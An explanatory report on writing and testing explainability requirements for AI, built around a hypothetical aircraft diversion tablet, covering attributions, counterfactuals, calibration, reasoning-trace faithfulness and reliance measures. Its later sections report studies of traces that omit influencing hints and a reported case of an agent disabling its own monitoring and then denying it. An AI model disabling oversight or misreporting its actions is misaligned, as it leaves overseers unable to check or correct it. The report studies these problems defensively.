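In 2019 the computer scientist Tim Miller reviewed work from philosophy and psychology and concluded that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. The answer depends on the alternative. If the captain asks "Why Northfield and not Eastmere?", the answer is passenger handling, but if the question is "Why Northfield and not our planned destination?", the answer is the hydraulic failure. A requirement for an explanation should therefore state which alternative the explanation must address. The nearest other suitable airport is a reasonable default, since a crew with a damaged aircraft would probably have considered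 it anyway.

In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a model called situation awareness-based agent transparency. It sorts the information a system can show into three levels: what the system is doing, why, and what it expects to happen, including how uncertain that is. On the tablet these might be "Proposing Northfield", "Ahead of Eastmere on passenger handling" and "Eastmere quicker to reach for another 4 min 30 s". In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues described earlier, showing uncertainty mostly helped people reject wrong advice, which is some reason to give the third level space on a crowded screen.

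*Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work*, by Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (2023), reviews what different groups need to know. The abstract mentions 236 articles, but the findings are based on 48 that the team examined closely. The team also found that people best understand explanations that compare one result with another. Many technical methods for explaining a single output give far more detail than users need.

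A reviewed study of autonomous ships shows how much needs can vary between groups. Engineers wanted information about the models and training data. The crew wanted to know what the ship was doing, what it would do next and when to take over. Passengers wanted confirmation that the ship could detect and avoid other objects.

Theis and colleagues recommend giving explanations when users are less busy, but a flight crew with a hydraulic failure can't wait for a quiet moment. They also report that causal information helps people decide in unfamiliar situations but can make people experienced in the field less confident and less accurate. A display that helped students choose an airport might therefore not help airline captains, so the airline should test it with captains.

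### Requiring grounds for trust

Theis and colleagues also found that natural language, speech and human-like appearance are among the features that make people trust a system. If the airline required explanations that increase pilots' trust, the developer might meet the requirement by giving the tablet a pleasant voice.

*On the Relation of Trust and Explainability* (Kästner, Langer and colleagues, 2021) argues that developers should aim for trustworthiness first. Explanations often fail to increase trust, sometimes only because the user already trusts the system completely. Developers also have little control over trust, which depends partly on users' past experience and their colleagues' opinions. They have much more control over how well the system works and what evidence they provide with it. If they neglect these, people will either avoid the system or trust it by mistake, and mistaken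 trust may not survive the first failure.

Kästner and colleagues define a system as trustworthy to a person in a given context if it works properly there and the person would be justified in believing that it does. A new cancer-detection system could be trustworthy to the engineer who built it but not to an oncologist who has no insight into it. The second condition goes beyond this report's definition of trustworthiness, but it is useful in a requirement because whoever writes the requirement must then ask what grounds a particular user will have for that belief. Kästner and colleagues deliberately leave "works properly" vague, so the writer must also specify what it means, for instance with the contract that Jacovi and Miller recommend, "rank airports by safety first".

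This changes both how the airline words a requirement and how it checks it. The airline might first have written, "The system shall explain its proposals so that pilots trust them." It could write instead, "The system shall give pilots the information they need to judge whether a proposal is sound for this flight." The airline would check the first version with a questionnaire about trust, and the second by counting how often pilots accept sound proposals and reject unsound ones. If the tablet warns that it has received no runway notices since 13:10, pilots will probably trust its ranking less, which would be a defect under the first wording but a success under the second.

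EASA is somewhat inconsistent about trust. It lists building users' trust among the purposes of operational explainability, but also says that an explanation warning of a malfunction won't increase trust. The second point is a good reason not to count trust scores towards the pass mark.

### Five requirements for the diversion system

The requirements below are for the crew who have about 90 seconds to decide. The numbers are invented. A real airline would set them with its pilots and check them in simulator trials.

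| | Recipient | Trigger | Content | Time limit | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | Both pilots | The system proposes an airport | The criterion that put it ahead of the nearest alternative, or a statement that no single criterion did | Appears with the proposal; takes 5 seconds to read | In every test case, making the airports equal on that criterion reverses their order; 90% of pilots can name it afterwards |
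| Omission | Both pilots | An input is missing or out of date, or conditions are outside those the developer tested | What is missing, and which airport it affects | Appears before the crew can accept | The notice appears in every test with an input removed; 90% of crews check the item before accepting |
| Brevity | Both pilots | The system makes a proposal during an emergency checklist | At most three lines: the reason, any omission, and how long the choice stays open | Takes 10 seconds to read; more detail within 3 seconds of a request | 95% of crews decide within 90 seconds, and they miss no more checklist steps than crews without the system |
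| Alternative | Captain | The crew reject a proposal | The best remaining airport, with its flight time, landing margin and main drawback | Within 3 seconds | After rejecting an unsound proposal, 90% of crews choose a sound airport |
| Record | Investigators and the airline's safety staff | Every proposal | Inputs and their times, weights, software version, what the screen showed and what the crew did | Available within 24 hours of a request | An outside engineer can reproduce the ranking in all of 50 sampled cases |

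The three-second limits come from a finding in the German review that experts expect a reply within three to four seconds.

A bad version of the reason requirement would be "The system shall justify its recommendations." The developer could comply by displaying "longer landing margin". The crew would notice nothing wrong, because they would read a sensible reason and land safely at Northfield, though after nine unnecessary minutes in a damaged aircraft. The airline would discover the failure only if someone compared the stated reasons with the calculations, perhaps after a flight that ended badly.

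A bad requirement about the system's omissions would be "The system shall inform users of its limitations." The developer would put a list in the manual, and pilots would learn it for a written test. Crews who had passed the test would still accept an airport with half its runway closed, much as the pilots bound for Hamburg forgot about traffic. Displaying the whole list during every flight wouldn't work either, because pilots would soon stop reading it.

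Even in the good version, the system can flag only the omissions its developer anticipated. The developer of the system that proposed Hanover knew that it ignored traffic. The developer could have foreseen that this would matter when a large airport nearby closed, and set the warning to appear in that case. Other omissions will be harder to foresee.

A developer who wants to be thorough might suggest replacing the requirement for brevity with "The system shall display all factors that contributed to the ranking". The German Aerospace Center's prototype, with its 16 categories and three airports, could then put 48 figures on a tablet. Some captains would try to read them and miss a checklist step or decide too late. Others would give up and accept the proposal. The airline would see late decisions in the simulator, or find from the tablet's records that crews accepted proposals without scrolling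 past the first few lines.

"The system shall support its position when challenged" is a bad way to write the requirement for an alternative. Under that wording, when the captain rejects Northfield, the tablet responds with four more reasons to go there. The aircraft keeps flying away from Eastmere while the captain reads them, so the delay itself strengthens the case for Northfield. The airline might notice in its records that crews reject a proposal and accept the same one a minute later.

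The record requirement is the easiest to write badly, because "The system shall log its decisions" sounds complete even though it doesn't specify what each entry must contain. After a landing on the half-closed runway, investigators might find only the entry "14:12, Northfield proposed". They couldn't tell whether the closure notice had reached the system or what the crew had seen. If the developer had updated the software since, nobody could rerun the calculation either.

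The requirements can also conflict. If both the runway notices and the weather report are missing, the tablet needs two of its three lines to list the omissions, which leaves one line for either the reason or the time remaining. The airline should decide in advance what to drop. An omission that could make the landing unsafe should probably come first, even if that leaves no room for the reason.

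## Choosing a kind of explanation and checking that it is accurate

EASA wants explanations to be valid but doesn't suggest how to show that they are. Explanations from the hypothetical diversion system are easy to check, because anyone can redo the sum and see that passenger handling decided the ranking. But the developer might replace the weighted sum with a neural network, or with a language model that writes the crew a short paragraph. The tablet could still show "longer landing margin" as the reason, and the airline would have no arithmetic to check it against. The airline's ability to catch a wrong explanation would then depend on the kind of explanation it had asked for.

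### Models that people can read

People can directly read a weighted sum, a short list of if–then rules or a small decision tree. Afroogh and colleagues write that such models provide their own explanations, which match what the models compute. They also point out that how opaque a model is depends on the reader. An engineer may understand a table of coefficients that means nothing to a pilot.

A model's size also affects whether people can check it. A decision tree that is five yes-or-no questions deep has at most 32 endings, and an engineer can go through them all. One that is 20 questions deep can have more than a million. A pilot could still follow the 20 steps that led to Northfield, but nobody could review the whole tree. A readable model may also depend on an unreadable one. If a neural network estimates the landing margin and a weighted sum combines it with the other scores, the crew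 can see how much the margin counted but not why Northfield's margin was scored 9.

To check that the explanation is faithful, an engineer can recalculate a sample of outputs from the recorded inputs. The main risk is that the software in use differs from the documented model, perhaps because the developer changed a weight. Recalculating can't show that the model is sensible. In a readable version of the pneumonia model, "lower risk because of asthma" would be a faithful explanation but a dangerous basis for treatment.

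### Feature attributions

A feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit or blame for an output. Developers use attributions on models that are too complex to read. The saliency maps described earlier do the same for parts of an image. Many attribution methods use a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. The inputs take the place of the members:

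φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* + *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here φ(*i*) is the attribution for input *i*, and *n* is the number of inputs. The sum runs over every set *S* of the other inputs, including the empty set, and |*S*| is the number of inputs in *S*. *v*(*S*) is the model's output when the inputs in *S* have their actual values and the rest have baseline values, such as averages. In effect, the formula switches the inputs from baseline to actual values one at a time and averages the change in output from switching input *i* over every possible order.

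Suppose a model estimates the risk that an aircraft will run off the end of a runway, using just two inputs:

| | Hydraulics working | Hydraulic failure |
|---|---|---|
| Dry runway | 1% | 5% |
| Wet runway | 3% | 15% |

The baseline is a dry runway and working hydraulics, and tonight the runway is wet and the hydraulics have failed. The attributions therefore have to account for a rise of 14 percentage points. If we switch the runway first, the water adds 2 points and the failure then adds 12. If we switch the hydraulics first, the failure adds 4 points and the water then adds 10. With two inputs, each order counts for half:

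- wet runway: (2 + 10) / 2 = 6 points
- hydraulic failure: (12 + 4) / 2 = 8 points

These add up to 14, as they should. But a pilot who reads "wet runway: 6 points" could easily conclude that a dry runway would lower the risk to 9%, when it would lower it to 5%. Most of the danger comes from the combination of water and failed hydraulics, and the formula splits that part evenly between them. A crew choosing between a wet runway and a dry one needs to know the full 10-point difference in risk.

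The attributions also depend heavily on the baseline. If the developer had chosen a wet runway as the baseline, the runway's attribution would be zero and the hydraulic failure would get all 12 remaining points. Both sets of figures are correct, so the display has to state its baseline. If the baseline is Eastmere's scores, the formula gives the same effects on Northfield's lead as the first section's table, including +1.8 for passenger handling.

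With 16 inputs there are 65,536 combinations to try, so software usually samples some of them, and the results can vary from run to run. Some combinations are also impossible, such as a distant airport with a flight time of two minutes, but the model's output for them still goes into the average.

One check is to reset the inputs with the largest attributions to their baseline values. The output should change more than it does when the tester resets the same number of randomly chosen inputs. A harsher check for saliency maps is to scramble the network's weights and draw the map again. If the map looks much the same, it can't be showing what the network learned. When Julius Adebayo and colleagues tried this in 2018, some widely used methods failed.

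### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the inputs that would alter the result. Software finds this change by running the system repeatedly with different inputs, so the method works even if nobody can understand the system's internal workings.

Northfield leads Eastmere by 1.1 points. The smallest change that would reverse the ranking is a drop of about 3.7 points in Northfield's score for either passenger handling or flight time, which each have a weight of 0.3. A score with a weight of 0.2 would have to fall by about 5.5 points. But flight time counted against Northfield, so it can't be why Northfield came first. The smallest change that would reverse a result isn't always what produced it. Making the airports equal on one criterion at a time, as in the earlier check, is a better way to learn what put Northfield ahead.

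A counterfactual can also be true but misleading. "Northfield would rank second if its landing margin score were 5.6 points lower" is correct, but it makes landing margin look decisive. A requirement should therefore limit counterfactuals to the smallest change that would alter the ranking, and specify how to compare a change in crosswind with one in flight time. The change should also be one that could really happen. "Eastmere would rank first if it had buses and hotel rooms tonight" is more useful to a crew than a figure of 3.7 points.

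Counterfactuals are the easiest explanations to test. The tester runs the system with the stated change to see whether the result flips, then with slightly less than the stated change, when the result should not flip. Searching for a smaller change that also flips the result takes longer. If a language model writes "I would have chosen Eastmere if its runway were longer", that sentence is a prediction about the model, and someone still has to run the model with a longer runway in the input to find out whether it is true.

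Letting users change the inputs themselves may be more useful than showing them one change. In a review that Afroogh and colleagues describe, Hoffman sorted the explanations from 34 systems into seven types. Explanations that adapt through interaction with users contributed most to their understanding but were the least used. A crew with 90 seconds can't experiment much, but the airline could use such a tool in training.

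### Probabilities

The tablet could also show how likely its proposal is to be sound, which would help the crew decide whether to spend their 90 seconds checking it. This probability is only useful if it is calibrated. A system is calibrated if a proportion *p* of the predictions to which it gives probability *p* turn out to be correct. Suppose the tablet has marked 200 proposals as 90% likely to be sound. If about 180 of them were sound, it is calibrated at that level. If only 150 were, the true figure is 75% and the tablet is overconfident.

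A system can be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated in particular conditions. The earlier system that did well near the coast and badly in the mountains was right half the time overall. If it showed "50%" on every flight, it would be perfectly calibrated overall, but the number wouldn't help anyone decide when to trust it. So the airline should check calibration separately for the conditions that matter, such as mountains, bad weather and damaged aircraft.

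Checking a system's stated confidence takes more data than people tend to expect. A system that is right 75% of the time will get at least 18 out of 20 cases right about once in 11 attempts, so a score of 18 out of 20 is weak evidence that a stated confidence of 90% is accurate. Emergencies are rare, so most of the cases will have to come from a simulator. Language models can also write "I am 90% sure", and that number needs the same check.

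### Cited evidence

A system can support a claim by quoting a document, such as the notice that gives the length of Northfield's runway. The screen looks the same whether the system based its answer on documents it had found or wrote the answer first and then looked for a document that agreed.

For many users this doesn't matter much, because they want to know whether the claim is true. A pilot can read "Runway open, full length, issued 13:10" in a couple of seconds and see that it supports the proposal and is an hour old. No pilot will open a 40-page document in an emergency, even if it supports the proposal just as well. When a citation is bad, usually the source doesn't exist, doesn't support the claim or is out of date, and a user can catch all of these by checking the source. But checking the sources won't show the user that a relevant document is missing. If the notice about Northfield's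 half-closed runway never reached the system, the proposal could be wrong even though every citation on the screen is accurate.

Faithfulness matters more to someone who wants to predict how the system will behave next time. To test it, an engineer can halve the runway length given in the notice and run the system again. If the tablet still proposes Northfield and cites the notice, the notice had little effect on the proposal.

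### Arguments for and against an answer

Language models can also argue for and against Northfield, either in one response or with two models taking opposite sides. This can raise points the crew haven't considered, such as traffic at Hanover in the simulator study. But the proposal may not have been based on any of these points. One test is to tell the model that the proposal is Eastmere and ask for the arguments again. If landing margin was a major consideration for Northfield and is now a minor one, the model is choosing its arguments to fit the proposal it was given.

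Arguments can be useful even if they don't reflect how the system reached its proposal. If the pilots know that extra flying is risky with failed hydraulics, they can weigh that point wherever it came from. But unless someone has checked that changing such points changes the proposal, the developer should not present them as the system's reasons, so the honest heading is "Points to consider" rather than "Why Northfield?" Each claim also needs evidence, because a well-organised argument can rely on a wrong runway length.

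### What a reasoning trace can show

Language models produce text a small piece at a time, and each piece depends on the text before it. Many now write a reasoning trace before they answer. Because the answer depends partly on the trace, writing it can help the model reach the answer, much as written working helps in long division. But the trace may leave out things that affected the answer. It also reads like a colleague thinking aloud. A careful dispatcher might say "Wait, that runway notice is an hour old", so readers who see this in a trace may assume that it comes from the same kind of thinking.

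Users often don't see the trace itself. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model's internal computation, the raw trace, the provider's summary of the trace, and the explanation in the finished product. Information can be lost at each step. A summary may leave out the hedging and changes of direction that showed how uncertain the reasoning was, and it may seem more coherent than the original. For example, if half of the raw trace was about whether the runway was open, but the tablet shows "Northfield, runway open", the crew don't see the doubt, which was the most useful part of the trace.

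Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which a trace can be unfaithful. Each needs its own test:

| How the trace misleads | Test | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer, then produces reasons that fit it | Plant a cue that changes the answer | The trace doesn't mention the cue |
| The model needs to write something to reach the answer, but the words don't reflect its computation | Cut or alter parts of the trace | The model does as well as before |
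| The exact wording carries information that readers can't see | Reword the trace without changing its meaning | The model does worse |

Researchers have used the cue test, usually called the hint test, more than enough to show how it works and where it falls short.

### The hint test

The test needs questions with a fixed set of answers. In the cockpit it might go like this:

1. Ask the model which airport to choose, and record the answer. Suppose it is Northfield.
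2. Ask the same question with a cue added that points to a different answer, such as "A senior captain thinks it should be Eastmere".
3. Compare the answers. If the model still chooses Northfield, set the case aside, because the cue had no visible effect.
4. If the model now chooses Eastmere, read the trace. If it mentions the captain's opinion as a reason, it is faithful in this respect. If it only mentions other things, such as the shorter flight, it isn't.
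5. Repeat this with hundreds of questions, and report the share of changed answers for which the trace mentioned the cue.

Models sometimes give different answers to the same question, so the tester should also repeat some questions without the cue and see how often the answers change. If 50 answers changed with the cue and 20 would have changed without it, a trace that doesn't mention the captain hasn't necessarily left out a cause of the change.

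In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced a way to test whether a model's stated reasoning is accurate. They added suggested answers and other biasing features to prompts, and found that these changed models' answers but went unmentioned in the stated reasoning. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used six kinds of hint to run a version of this test on models that write long reasoning traces. According to the summary in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The traces that left out the hints were longer than those that acknowledged them, so a trace's length is not evidence that it is accurate.

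Young then ran the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions and 41,832 runs. The rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model family and training method predicted the rate better than size did. The rate also varied with the kind of hint, from 35.5% for a hint about a previous answer to 53.9% for a suggestion from an expert. Several of these models were new when Young tested them, but the leading companies' models are more capable, so the figures may not apply to them.

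A user who sees only the answer is worse off. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, went back to the same experiments and looked at 10,506 cases in which a model had chosen the wrong answer the hint pointed to:

| Where the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In both the trace and the answer | 32.4% |
| In the trace only | 55.4% |
| In the answer only | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

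The answer showed no sign of the hint in about two-thirds of the cases, and neither the answer nor the trace did in about one in eight. The models again differed a great deal. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B followed hints in 819 cases, and none of its answers mentioned them. With Qwen3.5-27B, the hint appeared in the trace but not in the answer in only 19.6% of cases.

The exact percentages are uncertain, partly because Young searched for keywords, such as "professor" for an expert's suggestion and "source" or "pattern" for other hints. A model can refer to the professor in other words, which the search would miss, and a long trace can contain the word "source" by chance. Young also reports that changing the classification method can shift the measured rate by up to 30 percentage points. Developers who report "90% faithful" should therefore have to say how they decided what counted as a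 mention, and their figures are hard to compare unless they used the same method.

A good score also shows only that the model acknowledges the cues somebody thought to plant. The diversion system's preference for airports with hotels came from its design, and a model that always acknowledged a captain's opinion might still never mention hotels. The airline should plant cues that resemble the influences it is worried about. For example, it could change the number of hotel rooms at Eastmere, then check whether the proposal changes and whether the explanation mentions hotels.

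Helpful cues deserve as much attention as misleading ones. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A user would probably not complain about a hint that led to the right answer, but they would believe that the model had worked the answer out without help, and might trust it on the next puzzle, where there is no hint.

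### Newer models and shorter traces

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models. Monitorability is how well a monitor, usually another language model, can tell from the chain of thought what the model did and what influenced it. OpenAI gave a monitor different parts of the record, asked it questions about the model's behaviour and compared its answers with the truth. Some of the questions, like the hint test, checked whether a planted change affected the model's answer.

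Most of the decrease came from shorter traces. Under ordinary conditions, Astra's traces often left out evidence the monitor needed, and they were empty or nearly empty more often than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI compared traces of similar length, much but not all of the gap closed. In one set of health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, while the trace gave a rationale that looked independent of that opinion. But Astra's final answers mentioned the opinion more often than Sol's did. This is the opposite of the pattern Young found in the open-weight models, and it is better for users because they read the answers.

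A model that can do more without writing out its reasoning needs the trace less. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra on competition mathematics without a trace. Astra solved problems that the Institute rated at 30.9 minutes about half the time, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The Institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure. It also found the raw traces more compressed than before and somewhat harder to understand. On long simulated cybersecurity tasks, up to 80% of the trace summaries that users should have received were missing. A requirement to show users the reasoning summary would have failed there even if the summaries they did receive were accurate.

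A model can be harder to monitor without behaving worse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks produced roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour with Astra as with Sol. This is encouraging, though fewer flags are less reassuring if the monitors now have less to read.

Other developers report similar difficulties. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind calls the monitorability of its Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging compared to past models", but still finds its traces legible and informative. Anthropic has raised concerns like OpenAI's about its most powerful models. Its published scores for unfaithful reasoning show that the problem persists but is improving in its more powerful models. The companies use different tests, so a buyer can't use these reports to compare how faithful their traces are.

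### Why unfaithful traces are still worth reading

Traces are still useful, because even an incomplete one can contain a line that reveals a problem. In Young's data, the model mentioned the hint in its trace in nearly 88% of the cases where it followed the hint. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could read the trace did substantially better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and final output.

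How much a trace reveals seems to depend on how hard the question is. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) stopped two models at many points in their traces. At each point they used a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity, to predict the final answer, and asked another language model to work out the answer from the text so far. On questions that mostly needed recall, the probe could often predict the answer near the start, though the text that followed still read as if the answer were undecided. On graduate-level science questions, the probe and the other language model gained accuracy at almost the same rate for DeepSeek-R1, so the text reflected the model's progress towards an answer. For GPT-OSS-120B, the gap between the two was about half as large as on the recall questions. Backtracking and statements of sudden realisation appeared almost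 only in responses where the probe also detected a large shift.

So a trace is probably more informative when the model handles a difficult diversion with conflicting weather reports than when it gets a question it can answer from memory. Probes might also become a useful check on traces, but using them requires access to a model's internal activity, which an airline that rents a model from a developer won't have.

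A trace that matches the computation can still be too hard to evaluate. Li and colleagues had a panel of three AI judges assess other models' analyses of security flaws in computer code. The judges saw the code, the trace, the final answer and even the correct answer. For one model, the panel's overall verdict was right 42% of the time, while always choosing the most common verdict would have been right 53% of the time. Across three models, the panel rejected only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses. The judges unanimously accepted one that described a flaw that couldn't exist. Two human experts given the same material agreed with each other moderately well, so it was possible to judge the analyses. An airline that wants another AI system to review its traces should test that system too.

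A trace is best used as a source of leads. If it mentions hotels, the airline has good reason to investigate whether hotels are influencing the ranking, but if it doesn't, the airline has learned very little. For the same reason, nobody should require a developer to train its model to write acceptable traces. Davies and Bearman warn that penalising particular content in traces pushes a model to hide that content while the behaviour continues. A contract that forbade traces from mentioning hotels could easily produce a system that still preferred airports with hotels but left them out of its traces.

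It would be better to keep the tablet's language model out of the decision. Young describes a method in which the language model translates a question into a short program, and the program produces the answer. The program's steps faithfully show how the answer was calculated, although the translation can still be wrong. The diversion system could work similarly, with the weighted sum choosing the airport and the language model only putting the result into words. An engineer could then check each sentence against the figures. This doesn't work for open-ended questions that nobody can turn into a calculation.

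### Records of what an agent did

Some systems act as agents, carrying out tasks by using other software. People who work with an agent need to know what it has done, and the easiest way to find out is to ask it. If the diversion system has started the turn towards Northfield, the captain may ask whether it has told air traffic control. The answer "Yes, done" is also generated text and could be wrong, but the captain can check the radio log to see whether a message went out.

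OpenAI reported a clear example in October 2026. An agent working on a programming task removed the monitoring meant to catch misbehaviour and then told the user it had not. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI says it discovered the case on 6 October. It thinks the behaviour may be "benign" over-persistence with a task but has no satisfying explanation yet. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) identifies the model behind the agent as GPT-6 Astra.

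The agent's statement was false, and nothing in its wording would have shown that. The user didn't need to decide whether the agent was lying in the way a person lies. Asking the agent again would only have produced another statement to check, so a user has to compare an agent's statement with a record that the agent didn't write.

There are other known cases. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. In 25 of these, the agent both overstepped its task and used some form of deception. The catalogue covers only incidents that somebody noticed and reported, so it doesn't show how often agents do this.

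The software around the agent, not the agent itself, should record the agent's actions and store the record where the agent can't change it. The agent also shouldn't be able to turn off the recording. To check that the record is complete, a tester can have the agent carry out a list of known actions, including some that fail, and see whether they all appear with the right times. The tester should also compare the record with those of the systems the agent used. If it includes a message to air traffic control that is missing from the radio's record, one of the two records is wrong.

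An agent that works for hours can leave a record of thousands of entries, and a summary written by a language model may leave out the one that matters. OpenAI has given users more ability to inspect long sessions and view the actions taken, and its monitor can pause a session and prompt the user to look more closely. Reviewing the session at these pauses is a better use of a person's time than reading every entry, provided the monitor pauses at the right moments.

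Records also don't explain why an agent did something. OpenAI's system card notes that it can be hard to distinguish an honest mistake from deliberate underperformance by looking only at actions. A trace might help investigators tell the two apart, so they should keep both the record and the trace. The record is enough for a user who only needs to know whether something happened.

### Matching the explanation to the user

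The choice depends on what the user can check. A crew with 90 seconds can compare a quoted notice with the proposal but can't rerun the system, so someone else has to test the system's reasons in advance. A readable model makes those tests simple, so it is the better choice if it performs about as well as an opaque one. If it performs worse, the airline can ask for counterfactuals that the developer has tested, along with quoted evidence for the facts. The table assumes a user who knows the subject, has little time and can't rerun the system.

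| Kind of explanation | What the user can check at work | What someone must test beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Readable model | Most of it, if it fits on the screen | That the software in service matches the model on paper |
| Feature attribution | Very little, beyond whether the inputs are relevant | That resetting the top inputs changes the output most, and that the baseline makes sense |
| Counterfactual | Whether the change is realistic | That the stated change flips the result and a smaller one doesn't |
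| Probability | Nothing about a single figure | Calibration, separately for each important condition |
| Cited evidence | Whether the source exists, is current and supports the claim | That altering the source alters the answer |
| Arguments for and against | Whether each point is true and relevant | That the points change the answer, if the system presents them as its reasons |
| Reasoning trace | Individual facts, but not whether the trace is complete | Hint tests, altered traces and reworded traces |
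| Summary of a trace | Individual facts, but not what the summary left out | Everything that applies to the trace, and the summary against the trace |
| Record of an agent's actions | Whether a particular action took place | That the record is complete and the agent can't change it |

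## Testing whether explanations help people rely on the system correctly

Suppose the developer replaces "longer landing margin" with "ahead of Eastmere on passenger handling", and an engineer confirms that passenger handling did decide the ranking. The explanation is now faithful, but the airline still doesn't know how crews will respond to it. Some may see that hotels outweighed nine minutes of flying and choose Eastmere instead. Others may just be reassured that the tablet gave a reason. To find out, the airline has to give crews both sound and unsound proposals and count their responses.

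### Measuring reliance

We can test whether people rely on a system correctly by measuring the share of its right outputs that they follow, called agreement, and the share of its wrong outputs that they reject. Neither rate measures whether the system changed anyone's mind. In the Casablanca scenario, nearly all the pilots agreed with the system, but they would have gone to Casablanca anyway.

Researchers therefore often ask people for an answer before showing them the advice and again afterwards. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance, and 20 of them used a sequence like this. The table shows invented results for 200 decisions by crews using the tablet.

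| Crew's first choice | Tablet's proposal | Crew's final choice | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Sound | Sound | 110 |
| Unsound | Sound | Sound | 30 |
| Unsound | Sound | Unsound | 10 |
| Sound | Unsound | Sound | 12 |
| Sound | Unsound | Unsound | 8 |
| Unsound | Unsound | Unsound | 30 |

Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures for cases in which the person and the system initially disagree and one of them is right. When the person is wrong at first and the advice is right, relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switches to the right answer. If the person switches in 30 out of 40 such cases, it is 75%. When the person is right at first and the advice is wrong, relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person keeps the right answer. If the person keeps it in 12 out of 20 such cases, it is 60%.

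The same counts show whether the crew and the tablet do better together than apart. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) derives the conditions for this from the possible combinations of first answer, advice and final answer. If people never abandon an answer they share with the system, the conditions reduce to two comparisons. The pair does better than the system alone if people correct its errors more often than they wrongly refuse its good advice, here 12 times against 10. The pair does better than the people alone if the system corrects them more often than it misleads them, here 30 times against 8. The crews would have made a sound choice 65% of the time without the tablet, and the tablet 75% of the time without them. Together they do so 76% of the time, so the airline gains a lot from the tablet but very little from having a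 crew check it.

Measuring both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance can reveal a trade-off that accuracy alone doesn't show. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples had higher relative AI reliance than people who saw only which features mattered. But their relative self-reliance was somewhere between 1 and 25% lower than in people who saw no explanation. The examples seem to have made people more willing to give up their own answers, including correct ones.

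Both measures require a first answer. In the cockpit, choosing an airport before looking at the tablet would use up much of the crew's 90 seconds, and committing to a choice may itself make them more critical of the proposal. Neither measure counts cases where the person and the system both start out wrong. An airline could use the two-step procedure to learn why crews accept bad proposals, but it should also run trials in which the proposal appears straight away, as it would in flight.

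### Why trust questionnaires aren't enough

A questionnaire is much cheaper than a simulator, and its results are somewhat related to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who scored higher on a scale of trust and willingness to believe the system followed its advice more often. The correlation was 0.425, so the scores accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. Following advice also isn't the same as following it when it is right. People who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to score lower on the scale, so an airline that aimed for high scores might select against pilots who check the evidence.

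Confidence can also rise without any improvement in the decisions. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 students visual puzzles in which they had to work out the missing panel of a pattern. The students answered once without help, again after seeing an AI system's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation:

| | Accuracy | Confidence (1–5) |
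|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the system's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The system's answer made the students more accurate without making them more confident. The explanation raised only their confidence. If the researchers had only asked how sure the students felt, they would have credited the explanation with an improvement that came from the answer.

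### From reliance to accuracy

Once researchers have measured agreement and error recovery, they can put them into the formula used earlier to compare a more accurate system with a less accurate one:

accuracy = *a* × agreement + (1 − *a*) × error recovery

Here *a* is again the share of questions the system gets right.

Cohen and colleagues followed up their small study with two larger ones in which each person saw only one kind of support. They chose ten hard questions for each study so that the system was right on six, which makes *a* 0.6. One study used the same kind of visual puzzle, and the other used logic questions from the American law-school admission test. For people who saw explanations written by a language model, the sums are:

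- logic questions: 0.6 × 89.2% + 0.4 × 47.5% = 72.5%
- visual puzzles: 0.6 × 84.2% + 0.4 × 16.2% = 57.0%

Agreement was almost the same in the two studies, so nearly all of the gap comes from how often people corrected the system's errors. They corrected nearly half of the errors on the logic questions and about one in six on the puzzles.

| Study and support | Agreement | Error recovery | Accuracy |
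|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic, with probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Logic, with expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Logic, with model-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Puzzles, with probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Puzzles, with model-written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |

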